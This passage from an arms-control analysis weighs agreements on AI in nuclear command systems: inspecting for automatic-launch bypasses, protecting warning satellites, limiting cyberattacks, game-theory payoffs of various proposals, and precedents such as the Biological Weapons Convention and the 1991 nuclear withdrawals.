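One bypass could be enough, since Perimeter needed only a few rockets to broadcast launch orders to the whole missile force. A could also build a secret 21st post, or disconnect the bypass when it heard that inspectors were coming, because a connection, unlike a silo, can be removed at a day's notice.

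B's spies may provide better evidence than its inspectors, though not necessarily proof. Suppose B thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that A is cheating, then intercepts a message about "automatic execution". B would find such a message in 60 per cent of cases where A was cheating and 10 per cent of cases where it was not, since engineers also use the phrase for harmless tests. The message raises the chance that A is cheating to 24 per cent. B should ask questions, but would be wrong to conclude that A has broken the agreement.

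The agreement therefore needs a commission like the one under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, where B can raise its suspicion privately and A can offer an explanation or an extra visit. If A refuses, B can make the charge public, suspend the agreement or change its own forces. But B might keep quiet about a breach it had good reason to suspect in order to protect its source, because a public accusation that quoted the message would reveal to A which communications B can read.

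### Limits on attacks against command systems

An agreement not to attack NC3 would address a danger that human control does not. It would also build on a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war.

Early-warning satellites would be the easiest systems to protect. States could agree that no satellite may come within 100 kilometres of another country's warning satellite without notice. An intruder approaching at one metre per second would take about 28 hours to cover that distance, giving officials time to ask what it was doing. Many countries can track satellites, so the accused state could not easily deny the approach. The rule would not stop a fast missile launched from the ground.

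Cyberattacks are harder to restrict by agreement. Spying and sabotage can look alike at first, so the victim of an intrusion might not know whether it broke a ban on sabotage alone. A ban on all intrusion would be clearer, but intelligence agencies want to read their rivals' messages, partly to learn whether an attack is coming. AI could also help an intruder hide, or help a third country make its own intrusion look Chinese or American.

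The states would also have to decide which networks to protect. Attackers could use a full list as a guide to targets. If the agreement protected every network that carries any nuclear message, a country could route nuclear messages through its conventional air-defence system and declare the whole system off limits. A narrower rule for warning satellites and systems used only for nuclear command would leave out many shared networks, but both sides would know what it meant.

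### Which proposals change the games

Agreements can change the two-state games by altering what states gain from adopting AI or what they expect of each other. A promise alone has little effect on either. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B will hold back. If 95 per cent of restrained governments and 90 per cent of ambitious ones would publicly promise human control, B's promise raises A's estimate only to 41 per cent. If 80 per cent of restrained governments but only 20 per cent of ambitious ones would admit observers, an invitation to observers raises it to 73 per cent. In the original Stag Hunt, A holds back if the chance is at least one half, so only the invitation would change its decision.

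Better beliefs about B cannot solve a Prisoner's Dilemma, because A adopts AI even if it is certain that B will hold back. A verified ban might solve it. In that game, A gets 3 if it complies and 4 if it cheats without being caught. If B catches A and adopts AI too, A gets 2. Cheating therefore gives A an average of 4 − 2*d*, where *d* is the chance that B catches it, so A complies only if *d* is at least one half. The five-year inspections have a 61 per cent chance of catching A if there are four bypasses, but less than a one-half chance if there is only one. Even the 61 per cent figure overstates the deterrent, since A would have its advantage until B caught it.

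| Proposal | Effect on payoffs | Effect on beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint promise of human control | None, unless breaking it is costly | Very small |
| Shared definitions | None | None at first, but later evidence is easier to interpret |
| Ban with inspections | Cheating becomes less attractive | Large, if inspectors can see enough |
| Exchanges on testing | Accidents become less likely | Leaders may learn that accidents are more likely than they thought |
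| Crisis communication and launch notices | Accidents do less harm | Helps to explain an event, but reveals little about software |
| No attacks on NC3 | Holding back alone becomes less dangerous | Small, because intrusions are hard to see |

A good crisis hotline makes it safer to adopt AI, and so makes adoption a little more attractive. In the Stag Hunt with accidents, halving the harm from accidents, from 0.5 to 0.25, raises the confidence A needs in B's restraint from 25 to 37.5 per cent. The hotline is still worth having, since each state's result when both adopt improves from 1 to 1.5, but it works best together with a limit on adoption.

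### Are unverified promises worth making?

Sceptics can point to the statement that Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed in Shenzhen, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia endorsed it with the other NPT nuclear-weapon states in January 2022, invaded Ukraine weeks later, and has used nuclear rhetoric during the war. Few governments want an algorithm that decides to launch nuclear weapons, which partly explains why, as Perry World House observes, they have found it fairly easy to disavow one.

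An unverified promise can also favour the less open side. The false report about a Chinese ship became public because people familiar with it spoke to CNN. A similar mistake in China might never become public. If both countries promised not to use AI in a certain way, journalists and members of Congress would help enforce the American promise, while China could break its own with much less risk of exposure.

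The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the serious risk of banning a whole class of weapons without routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Supporters of the convention argue that this breach did not deprive the United States of a weapon it wanted, since it had already given up biological weapons in 1969 because it saw little use for them.

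Unverified restraint has also reduced nuclear risk. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that they would withdraw large numbers of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Thousands of warheads left ships and forward bases. American officials later accused Russia of not doing everything it had promised, but both countries' forces became less dangerous to handle in a crisis.

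A rule can shape military planning even if no foreign government checks compliance. Suppose American planners have two ways to disrupt Chinese air defences, and one goes through a network that also carries missile warnings. If the United States has promised not to interfere with such networks, the planners have a reason to choose the other route, and a lawyer or senior officer can hold them to the promise. Similarly, if engineers know from the start that a person must authorise each launch order, they can build the system around that step, which is easier than adding it later.

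During a crisis, a promise not to attack satellites gives leaders an agreed reason to ask about a failed satellite before they retaliate. It could also make them angrier if a satellite breaks down by itself, because they may think the other side broke its promise. The two sides therefore need a channel for comparing what they know.

The biological weapons case suggests which promises a government can safely make without verification. The United States would lose little by permanently giving up automatic launch orders, even if China cheated, because American commanders do not want such a system and their submarines could still retaliate. It would risk much more by promising, without verification, to stop using AI to find mobile missiles.
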